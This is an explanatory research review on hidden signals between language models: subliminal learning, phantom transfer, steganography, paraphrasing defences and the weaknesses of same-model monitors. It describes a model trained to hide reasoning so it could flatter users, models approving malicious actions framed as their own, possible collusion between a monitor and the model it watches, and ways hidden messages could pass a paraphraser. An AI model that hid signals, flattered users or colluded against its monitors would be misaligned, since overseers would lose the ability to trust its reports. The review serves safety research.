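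If a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour more accurately, they contain information those predictors can use. If they help more than explanations written by other models, some of that information is specific to the model under study. People may still be unable to use it. If the explanations improve people's predictions, that is direct evidence that similar readers can use them for questions like those in the test. But finding no clear improvement among 28 volunteers doesn't show that the information is missing, because a study that small can't detect small effects.

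*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's usefulness from its plausibility and faithfulness, and warns that unfaithful explanations may give people unjustified confidence in a model. Measuring that risk requires tests on people. Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident, but their accuracy barely changed. A test that used only models as predictors would not have shown this.

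## Hidden signals between related models, and paraphrasing as a defence

A model can also learn something from a text that no person would find in it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model developed a preference for owls after training on lists of numbers written by a copy of the same model that already preferred owls. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, mostly disappeared between unrelated models, which is strong evidence that models with a common origin can pass each other signals that people can't see.

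### Owls in lists of numbers

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The teacher is a model with an instruction such as "You love owls." It receives a few three-digit numbers and continues the list, and the researchers throw away answers that contain anything but numbers. They then fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. Finally, they ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

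*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students in the original experiment chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline did. Later replications found similar or larger effects. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B and a teacher that loved cats, and the student chose cats in 91.1% of its answers. The figure was 3.1% before training and 2.9% for a control student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers, so training on numbers doesn't by itself create a preference for cats.

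The effect extends beyond animals to harmful behaviour. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes teachers that gave malicious-seeming answers. Their students also gave more unethical and dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

In the original study, this worked only when the two networks were very similar, such as separately fine-tuned versions of one base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) gives an example with a skill, counting letters. A Qwen teacher that was good at this answered ordinary instructions, and students trained on its answers. A student from the same base model improved at the skill by 16.8 percentage points in one setup and 32.5 in another. A student built on Nemotron, an Nvidia model, reached only 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.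 Nemotron was able to learn the task, since direct training raised it to 80.9%.

### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single training step. According to the summary in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), under suitable conditions, a student that starts from the teacher's original weights and trains on the teacher's outputs will move in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change.

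A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Suppose its output on number prompts is *a* + *b*, and its preference for owls is *a*. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises *a* by 0.1, which also raises its output on number prompts by 0.1. The student starts from the teacher's original weights and is trained to match the new output. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so *a* and *b* each rise by 0.05. The student gains half of the teacher's added preference for owls, although it was trained only on numbers.

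The same reasoning works for any number of weights when the student minimizes squared error. Write Δ for the teacher's small change in weights, J for how strongly each weight affects the outputs, and η for the size of the student's step. The student's change is then ηJᵀJΔ, and its overlap with the teacher's change is

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so a small step never takes the student in the opposite direction. The overlap is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on the outputs the student copies. The argument holds only if J is the same for both models, which is true when they start from the same weights. In a different model, fondness for owls might be *a* − *b*, and raising both weights by 0.05 would leave it unchanged.

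The theorem gives only the direction of a small step, so it doesn't tell us how large the effect is after thousands of steps. It also applies to teachers whose weights have changed, whereas many later experiments only gave the teacher an instruction.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that giving a teacher model the instruction "You love cats" acts much like adding one fixed vector to its activations. Training a student on numbers the teacher wrote shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. Reversing that shift removed more than half of the preference the student had acquired. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference.

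This also suggests why the effect is weak across models. Adding a model's own preference vector made that model better at predicting number lists it had written under the same preference. But adding OLMo's vectors made OLMo, an open model from another family, worse at predicting Qwen's lists. A preference for cats seems to change each model's choice of numbers differently. A related model can link the change to cats because the same internal direction produces both the change and the preference, but a person reading the lists sees only numbers.

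### Exceptions to the common-base rule

The effect depends on the training setup. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models when the teacher's bias came from an instruction, and none for a more complex bias, "AI is superior to humans". *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.

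Feng and colleagues showed that a student can acquire the preference without LoRA. With 25,800 lists, a student with all its weights trained chose cats 3% of the time, compared with 87% for one with the smallest possible LoRA adapter. But with 500,000 lists, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating lists didn't make up for having fewer of them. Larger adapters trained 40 times on the same 10,000 lists acquired less of the preference than those trained twice on 25,800.

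A common base model isn't strictly necessary either. Tang and colleagues tested small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, some of which differ only in their starting weights or the order of their training data. They counted how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. For those runs, they also measured how much higher the student's probability was than its matched control's.

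| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect appears in every row but is far weaker when the models differ. The advantage of a common base disappeared in a second experiment, where students trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of on text it had written. Those probabilities can directly reveal that the teacher favors animal words, so the signal is much less hidden. In a related version of the experiment, removing animal names from the training objective sharply reduced the transfer.

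Preferences can also cross between model families through ordinary prose, an effect called phantom transfer. Andrew Draganov and colleagues gave general instructions to teacher models that had a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, and removed every answer that seemed to refer to it. Students from other families trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work in which people and models could often identify the preference by reading those answers. Much of this transfer therefore seems to depend on faint hints in the meaning of the text, which any capable reader can use and which the number lists lack.

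### Learning from many texts and decoding one

A student in these experiments trains on thousands of texts, whereas an explanation's reader usually has only one. If an ordinary model includes the number 347 in 10% of its lists and a cat-loving one includes it in 11%, someone who sees a single list will guess correctly which model wrote it about 50.5% of the time. With 10,000 lists, the expected counts are 1,000 and 1,100, and each typically varies by only about 30. Guessing "cat-loving" whenever the count is above 1,050 would then be right about 95% of the time.

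Tang and colleagues found that shifts of this kind can pass on part of the preference. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. Pythia students trained on these draws still acquired 40% to 92% as much of the preference as those trained on the real lists. OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36% as much, so the order of the numbers, or their relation to the prompt, must have mattered more in those models.

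Training on the lists conveys the trait to a model much more effectively than reading them does. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the original researchers had failed to remove some meaningful references to the trait. But Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that wrote the numbers could identify the trait behind them no better than chance.

A decoder with fixed weights can't learn such quirks from one description to the next. The reconstructor in a natural language autoencoder can, because it trains on texts from a verbalizer that began as a copy of the same model. This is close to the situation where subliminal learning is strongest. But subliminal learning passes on one trait that influences the whole dataset, while a reconstructor has to recover a different state from each text. A hidden signal would help with that only if it were strong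 enough to read in a single explanation. The owl experiments make such a signal more plausible, but they don't show that one exists.

### The logic of the paraphrase test

One way to look for such signals is to have another model reword the explanation while keeping its meaning. If the decoder then recovers less, the lost information probably depended on the form of the text, such as the exact words, their order or the punctuation. Whatever it still recovers came from the meaning or from the decoder's own knowledge.

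Suppose an activation comes from a question in English about how Ada makes soup. The explainer writes "Recipe for soup, from Ben", and the decoder recovers four facts. A paraphraser then changes the text to "Ben's instructions for making soup".

| Fact | How the decoder recovered it | After rewording |
|---|---|---|
| The subject is cooking | The ordinary meaning of "recipe" | Still recovered |
| The name is Ada | The pair writes "Ben" for Ada | Still recovered |
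| The text is a question | The pair puts the dish before the name only for questions | Lost |
| The language is English | Most texts are in English | Still recovered |

The decoder would have guessed English without any explanation, so that fact belongs in the baseline. The share of the explanation's contribution that survives is

(score after rewording − score without the explanation) / (score before rewording − score without the explanation)

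which is (3 − 1)/(4 − 1), or two-thirds. The test has correctly exposed the signal in the word order. But it has let the false name through, as Anthropic's rewording tests could also have done.

The decoder may do worse after paraphrasing even without a hidden signal, because the paraphraser changed the meaning or because the new style is unfamiliar. Researchers can estimate these losses by also paraphrasing honest descriptions from a writer that never trained with the decoder. Only a larger drop in performance on the explainer's texts would point to a signal in the wording rather than the meaning.

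### Rewording a model's reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied this test to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They worried that a model might encode useful steps in its phrasing that human readers would miss. They collected 100 samples of reasoning from a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model for each problem in eight multiple-choice tasks.

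Another model reworded the beginning of each sample, and the original model continued from the reworded text and answered. The researchers didn't reword whole samples because the last sentences almost always state the answer, and a faithful paraphrase would reveal it. They also withheld the question from the paraphraser to keep it from working out the answer and including it.

Accuracy after rewording closely matched accuracy with the original reasoning on almost all tasks. Lanham and colleagues conclude that the phrasing was unlikely to encode the information behind the accuracy gains. However, only the algebra task, where written reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, gave the test much chance to detect useful steps hidden in the phrasing. Reasoning raised accuracy by less than 5 points on six of the other tasks and lowered it on the last, so rewording had little or no gain to remove.

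One of their examples also shows how rewording can lose meaning. In the original reasoning, "the only similarity" between light and sound is that both are waves. In the paraphrase, they are similar in being waves but differ in many fundamental ways. The word "only", which could rule out the other answers, is missing.

### Measuring how much can get through

Finding no drop in one model's accuracy doesn't show how much a model could hide if it tried. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) therefore tested paraphrasing against deliberately hidden messages.

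Hidden reasoning can be useful to a model. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-3.5 to conceal an intermediate result in harmless-looking wording, then asked it political questions. Its task was to tell users what they wanted to hear, which required working out their politics in several steps. The model matched users' views 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it had to answer directly.

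To test paraphrasing as a defence, the researchers built programs that answered a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer. A paraphraser reworded the answer, and another program tried to recover the string. The programs could call on language models and use methods that the models of the time might not have managed alone, because the researchers wanted a cautious estimate of how much a model could hide.

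The capacity of such a channel is the average amount of information that gets through. If the string has *n* bits and the decoder recovers all of it in a share *f* of cases, their estimate is

capacity = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

The capacity formula treats every imperfect recovery as pure noise, even when the string is partly correct, so it can underestimate the capacity. For example, a 30-bit string that is recovered in full 5% of the time gives a capacity of about 1.2 bits. Two other ways of estimating the capacity gave similar results.

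Without a defence, some of the methods hid several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. Paraphrasing almost always reduced this to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. In most tests, GPT-3.5 reworded answers by the stronger GPT-4. Roger and Greenblatt wanted a paraphraser too weak to read a hidden message, because one that could read it might also preserve it.

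The best version of the defence also gave the paraphraser the question, with instructions to keep only what was relevant to answering it. On maths problems, the paraphrased GPT-4 answers kept almost all of their advantage over GPT-3.5's own answers, so the paraphraser was passing on GPT-4's work rather than just answering the question itself.

Three bits can pick out one of eight prearranged messages, which is too little for most hidden reasoning but enough for a warning. An explanation of 500 tokens is roughly 2 kilobytes of English, so at 3 bits per kilobyte it could carry about 6 bits, and a model needs only 1 to signal that it suspects a test. The rate comes from simple methods and models that are now very old, so it is weak evidence of how much a current model could get past a paraphraser.

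### When the signal survives

Training can teach models to get around a paraphraser. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) cites an experiment in which two models trained against a paraphraser still passed hidden information. It suggests training with one paraphraser and deploying with a very different one. Roger and Greenblatt measured a low capacity, but they tested fixed methods that could not adapt to the paraphraser.

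A paraphraser can also add its own signal. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it faithfully reword sentences such as "The software update greatly improved system performance." A second model scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for keeping the meaning. The researchers kept only paraphrases that scored above 0.95 and had no words related to the animal. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these.

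The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points compared with a student trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The rise was 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 3 for elephants and wolves, and it wasn't statistically significant for owls. Even when the original sentences insulted dolphins, the dolphin-loving paraphraser raised the preference by 18.1 points. Softened insults are unlikely to explain this, because a check of the accepted paraphrases found softening or reversal in fewer than 0.5% of them. The researchers read flagged paraphrases themselves, but no one systematically checked by hand whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning, so subtle differences remain possible.

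Blank and colleagues found that a single vector largely explains transfer through paraphrases too. A paraphraser from the same family as the explainer and decoder is therefore a poor choice for cleaning the decoder's training text, since it may replace one hidden signal with another. The risk is smaller when a decoder with fixed weights reads one reworded explanation, because the student had to train on thousands of paraphrases to acquire the preference.

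Draganov and colleagues tried many ways of cleaning the text to remove phantom transfer, and none worked reliably, even when the defender knew which preference to look for. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, looked for traces in whole datasets instead of single texts. They used a model to turn each answer into a vector, averaged the vectors, and subtracted the average for clean answers to the same prompts. They then compared the result with a large vocabulary of possible topics.

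For answers from a teacher that favoured Catholicism, the nearest words included "spirituality" and "dignity". The method scored 0.83 at identifying the topic when the researchers had a clean version of the teacher and 0.46 when they didn't, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The trace is a slight bias in subject matter across thousands of answers. A faithful paraphrase of each answer would probably preserve this bias, because it is part of the meaning.

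### What rewording can't detect

A paraphrase test doesn't catch a false claim if the paraphraser preserves it. It also doesn't catch a prior that the writer and decoder share, because the prior was never in the text. Swapping the decoder, as Dingeto did, is a better test for a private code.

An explainer can also send a signal by choosing what to mention. If it mentions the weather only when the model suspects it is being tested, every sentence may be true, and every faithful paraphrase will still mention the weather. Feng and colleagues studied a related effect called logit-linear selection. Without writing any new text, researchers select pairs of preferred and rejected answers from an existing collection, keeping those where an instruction to love owls most shifts a model towards the preferred answer. Student models trained on these pairs developed a stronger preference for owls. The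 signal lay in which pairs were selected, so someone checking one pair at a time would have no reason to suspect it.

Rewriting more freely could remove more of these signals, but it would also destroy more legitimate detail. In Roger and Greenblatt's tests, rewording barely affected the quality of maths answers but reduced it by 8% on general instructions. They also point out that some choices are hard to change safely. A paraphraser may flag an unusual example as a possible message but fail to find another that works as well, or it may be unable to determine whether two lines of code can be swapped without breaking the program. In an explanation of an activation, a name or number might be the most important fact or an arbitrary signal, and a paraphraser that can't see the activation can't determine which.

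A stronger paraphraser would make fewer such mistakes, but it may also be better at reading hidden messages and more likely to preserve them. As models improve, the gap between the strongest model and the strongest paraphraser that can be trusted may grow. Roger and Greenblatt warn that paraphrasing could then reduce quality too much.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, offer a measure that doesn't depend on rewording. They compare a receiver, which may know a code, with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both do a task with and without the text, and the steganographic gap is

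gap = receiver's improvement from the text − sentinel's improvement from the text

If the text raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 80% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%, the gap is 20 percentage points, and the sentinel is missing two-thirds of the text's usable information. In the four-name example, where the explainer always writes the wrong name, the partner improves from 25% to 100%. A sentinel that ignores the text stays at 25%, so the gap is 75 points. The gap reveals the swapped names, which would survive even repeated faithful rewording. In Anwar and colleagues' controlled experiments, the gap changed systematically with the hidden code's strength and the monitor's ability.

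The measure can miss a message that the receiver fails to use, and decoders are not always reliable. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found 168 texts with a hidden message that a checking program could reconstruct but the decoder missed. The researchers also changed one character of the hidden message in 58 other texts, and in 44 of them the decoder still returned the original message.

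The gap also depends on the choice of sentinel. A sentinel from another model family may lack the receiver's background knowledge, which is also a problem in decoder swaps. A copy of the receiver avoids this problem but may also decode the signal, which would shrink the gap even though people still couldn't read the message.

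## When a monitor shares a model with what it watches

A monitor reads a system's work and flags anything that looks wrong. Developers often use a language model as the monitor, and often the system it watches runs on the same model. For example, a coding agent may review its own patch before submitting it. In the audits for Anthropic's recent system cards, a Claude-based investigator read Claude's transcripts together with explanations from a verbalizer that had also started as Claude.

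A monitor that shares a model with what it watches has the same problem as self-decoding. When a copy of the explainer decodes an explanation, the two copies agree on what the text conveys, but the text may still be false. Likewise, when a same-model monitor approves an action, this shows only that two runs of one model agree. Suppose a model believes that a command only lists files, when it also deletes them. The model will use the command, and a second copy reading the transcript will see nothing wrong.

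A monitor that shares a model with the system it watches may share its blind spots, missing a fault because both lack the knowledge needed to detect it. The monitor may also detect a fault but judge it too leniently because the work is its own or reads like its own. Or it may detect the fault and deliberately not report it, to help the system. A monitor with different knowledge can fix a blind spot, and presenting the work differently may reduce leniency, but neither necessarily prevents deliberate coordination.

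### Faults that both reviewers miss

Two reviewers who each miss 20% of faults both miss 4% if their errors are independent, and 20% if they miss exactly the same ones. In between, the rate of joint misses rises in step with the correlation between their errors (ρ), just as it does for two readers who accept false claims. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 language-model judges to check product labels for online shops. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Here is what those values would mean for 1,000 faults, of which the first reviewer misses 200:

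| Second reviewer | ρ | Both miss | Second catches what the first missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 40 | 160 |
| Another family | 0.34 | 94 | 106 |
| Same family | 0.53 | 125 | 75 |
| Identical errors | 1 | 200 | 0 |

The middle rows are only illustrations, because the correlation varies with the task and *SynthAVE* counted errors of every kind, not just missed faults.

Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer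 than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors.

A monitor's miss rate on ordinary faults may also understate how often it misses faults when it watches its own model, because those faults come from mistakes the monitor is especially likely to share. Kim and colleagues show how shared mistakes distort grading when a judge uses its own answers as the answer key. The judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake, and it can't give credit for a right answer to a question it got wrong. The judges in their study overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

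Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems. One model, the solver, keeps producing answers until another, the verifier, accepts one. In the long run, the verifier's contribution is

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a solver gets 70 of 100 answers right and the verifier accepts 63 of those. If it also accepts 24 of the 30 wrong answers, 63 of the 87 accepted answers are right (72%), a gain of 2 points over the solver's 70%. If it accepts only 9 wrong answers, the gain is about 18 points.

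Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked another family's. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Lu and colleagues suggest that some recent models gain little from a separate check because they already check their work while solving. Qwen3 models did this in 96% of their outputs, so their wrong answers have usually already passed one check by the same model.

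### Measuring how similar two models' mistakes are

Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The measure calculates observed agreement on a multiple-choice question by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.2, their agreement is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The measure then averages this agreement over all questions.

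Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. With *k* options per question, and average probabilities p₁ and p₂ on the right answer,

chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1)

For two models that give the right answer an average probability of 0.8 on four-option questions, the agreement expected by chance is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.80, κ is 0.147/0.347, or 0.42. A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. Unlike a simple correlation of errors, κ counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

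Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve high scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct, compared with 67% for Llama 3.1 70B. Yet the small Qwen model scored lower than the Llama model, 41% to 51%, on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have known answers.

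They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the adjustment for chance. If this continues, oversight by other models will become less independent just as people find it harder to spot the remaining errors. The researchers found only a correlation, using multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. The panels from 2026 show that shared errors are still common, but not whether the trend has continued.

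### Preference for familiar text

A judge may also favour a text because of who wrote it or how it is written. An early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. The models favoured their own summaries, and GPT-4 could tell its own from others' 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing better, their self-preference grew in proportion.

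Later studies explained much of this apparent bias in other ways, such as that a capable model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that when capable models preferred their own answers, those answers were often better, but that models also favoured their own answers when they were worse.

A judge that seems to favour its own answers may just be guessing because it can't solve the problem. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for the other model's answer as often as its own, the cause is poor judgement of that question rather than bias. Over 37,448 comparisons, poor judgement accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

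The rest varied by model. On one set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B's probability of voting for a wrong answer was 19 points higher when the answer was its own, while Llama 3.1 8B showed almost no difference. This is only partly reassuring for monitoring, because a monitor that guesses will still miss faults. But it suggests that a more capable monitor would often help more than an unrelated one.

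Judges also favor other models from their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four open model families and never let a judge assess its own output. Each family's answers got more support from a judge in that family than from the other judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The more obvious comparison, between a judge's support for its own family and its support for others, had made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, largely because Qwen's answers were better.

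Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to the judge, per token. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for predictability, the family effect in their statistical model shrank by 61%. This is consistent with familiarity causing the preference, but doesn't prove it. An explanation written by a model from the monitor's family will also tend to be familiar to the monitor, whether or not it is true.

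If style is the cause, hiding the author's name should do little. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%. Rewording is more promising but unreliable. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that small changes in wording reduced judges' preference for their own wrong answers, but the preference returned when the researchers removed more of the differences in style. This is possibly because a judge still agrees with the content of its own wrong answer after the style is gone, in which case the remaining problem is a blind spot.

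Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided differences in style by having ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each choose 20 story ingredients from the same 200 prewritten sentences. The models then rated one another's choices. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. But labeling a set "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its average score by about 0.4 on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true.

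### Leniency towards a model's own actions

A more serious bias appears when a model reviews something it has just done. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, showed ten models the same actions both in a new conversation, as material from the user, and in the current conversation, as something the model had done itself. Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it was presented as their own. In one setting, they became five times as likely to approve a code patch that followed malicious instructions planted in the files.

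In another test, a model rated patches that it had written. In a new conversation, it almost always rated working patches above broken ones, scoring 0.99 where chance is 0.5. The score fell to 0.92 when it rated the patch in a later turn of the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same response. In extreme cases, Claude Opus 4 gave a leak of confidential documents a risk rating of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

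The model and the action were the same in both conditions, so neither missing knowledge nor familiar style alone can explain the difference. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch had little effect. The bias was strongest when the model had produced the work itself, and it often vanished when the researchers inserted another model's work into the conversation as if it were the monitor's own. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed collection of examples could therefore miss the problem. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias, but moving the work to a new conversation is an easy way to avoid much of it.

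Anthropic tested a narrower kind of favouritism for its Claude Mythos Preview system card in April 2026. Claude models graded the safety of transcripts after being told that either Claude or another company's model had written them. Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient towards supposed Claude transcripts. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6 the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and for an earlier version of Mythos Preview it was less than 0.1 and not statistically significant. A weaker Claude model had in fact written all the transcripts, so that the graders would not assess their own work. The small differences are good evidence that the label had little effect on the stronger models, but the test did not measure how those models treat their own actions.

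### Telling a blind spot from collusion

Experiments have shown that explaining and scoring models can be led to coordinate. But a monitor that keeps letting its own model's faults through isn't necessarily colluding. Khullar and colleagues note that their results resemble collusion, although the models they tested were very unlikely to be scheming.

When a monitor passes a fault in its own model's work, showing it the same fault in work by an unknown author and in a different style can narrow down the cause. If it still misses the fault, it probably has a blind spot. If it catches the fault, it has the necessary knowledge, and the cause could be leniency or coordination. The monitor's verdicts alone may not show which. Reading the models' output may not either, since related models can pass on signals that people can't see.

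### When a same-model monitor is justified

A same-model monitor may also be best at interpreting the system. Trained copies of a model have predicted its answers better than other models did, and related models are often better at reading its activations. The same model may also be the most capable monitor available, and *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that models better at a task were also better at judging it.

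A more independent second reviewer can be the worse choice if it misses too many faults. Suppose the first reviewer still misses 20% of faults, and the developer can add either a relative that also misses 20% or an outsider that misses 40%. With the correlations from *SynthAVE*, the first reviewer and the relative both miss 125 faults in 1,000, while the first reviewer and the outsider both miss 147. If the outsider missed only 20%, they would both miss 94.

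To justify a same-model monitor, a developer would need to test it on the watched model's own faults, under the conditions in which the monitor will be used. A check from outside the model family, such as running the code or having an expert review it, should establish which actions are faulty. The developer could then compare the monitor with a capable monitor from outside the family, at the same rate of false alarms, and count how many faults each catches that existing checks miss. If the argument for the same-model monitor is that it has inside knowledge, it should catch more of these faults than the outside monitor. High agreement with the watched model would not be evidence that the monitor works. Even a good result would leave some risk of deliberate coordination, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

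Developers can collect this evidence fairly easily for code, but not for claims about a model's hidden reasoning, because they have no reliable way to label the faults. A same-model monitor's approval of such claims is weak evidence. Its warnings can still be useful, because shared blind spots and leniency mostly make a monitor miss faults rather than invent them, and people can investigate each warning by other means.
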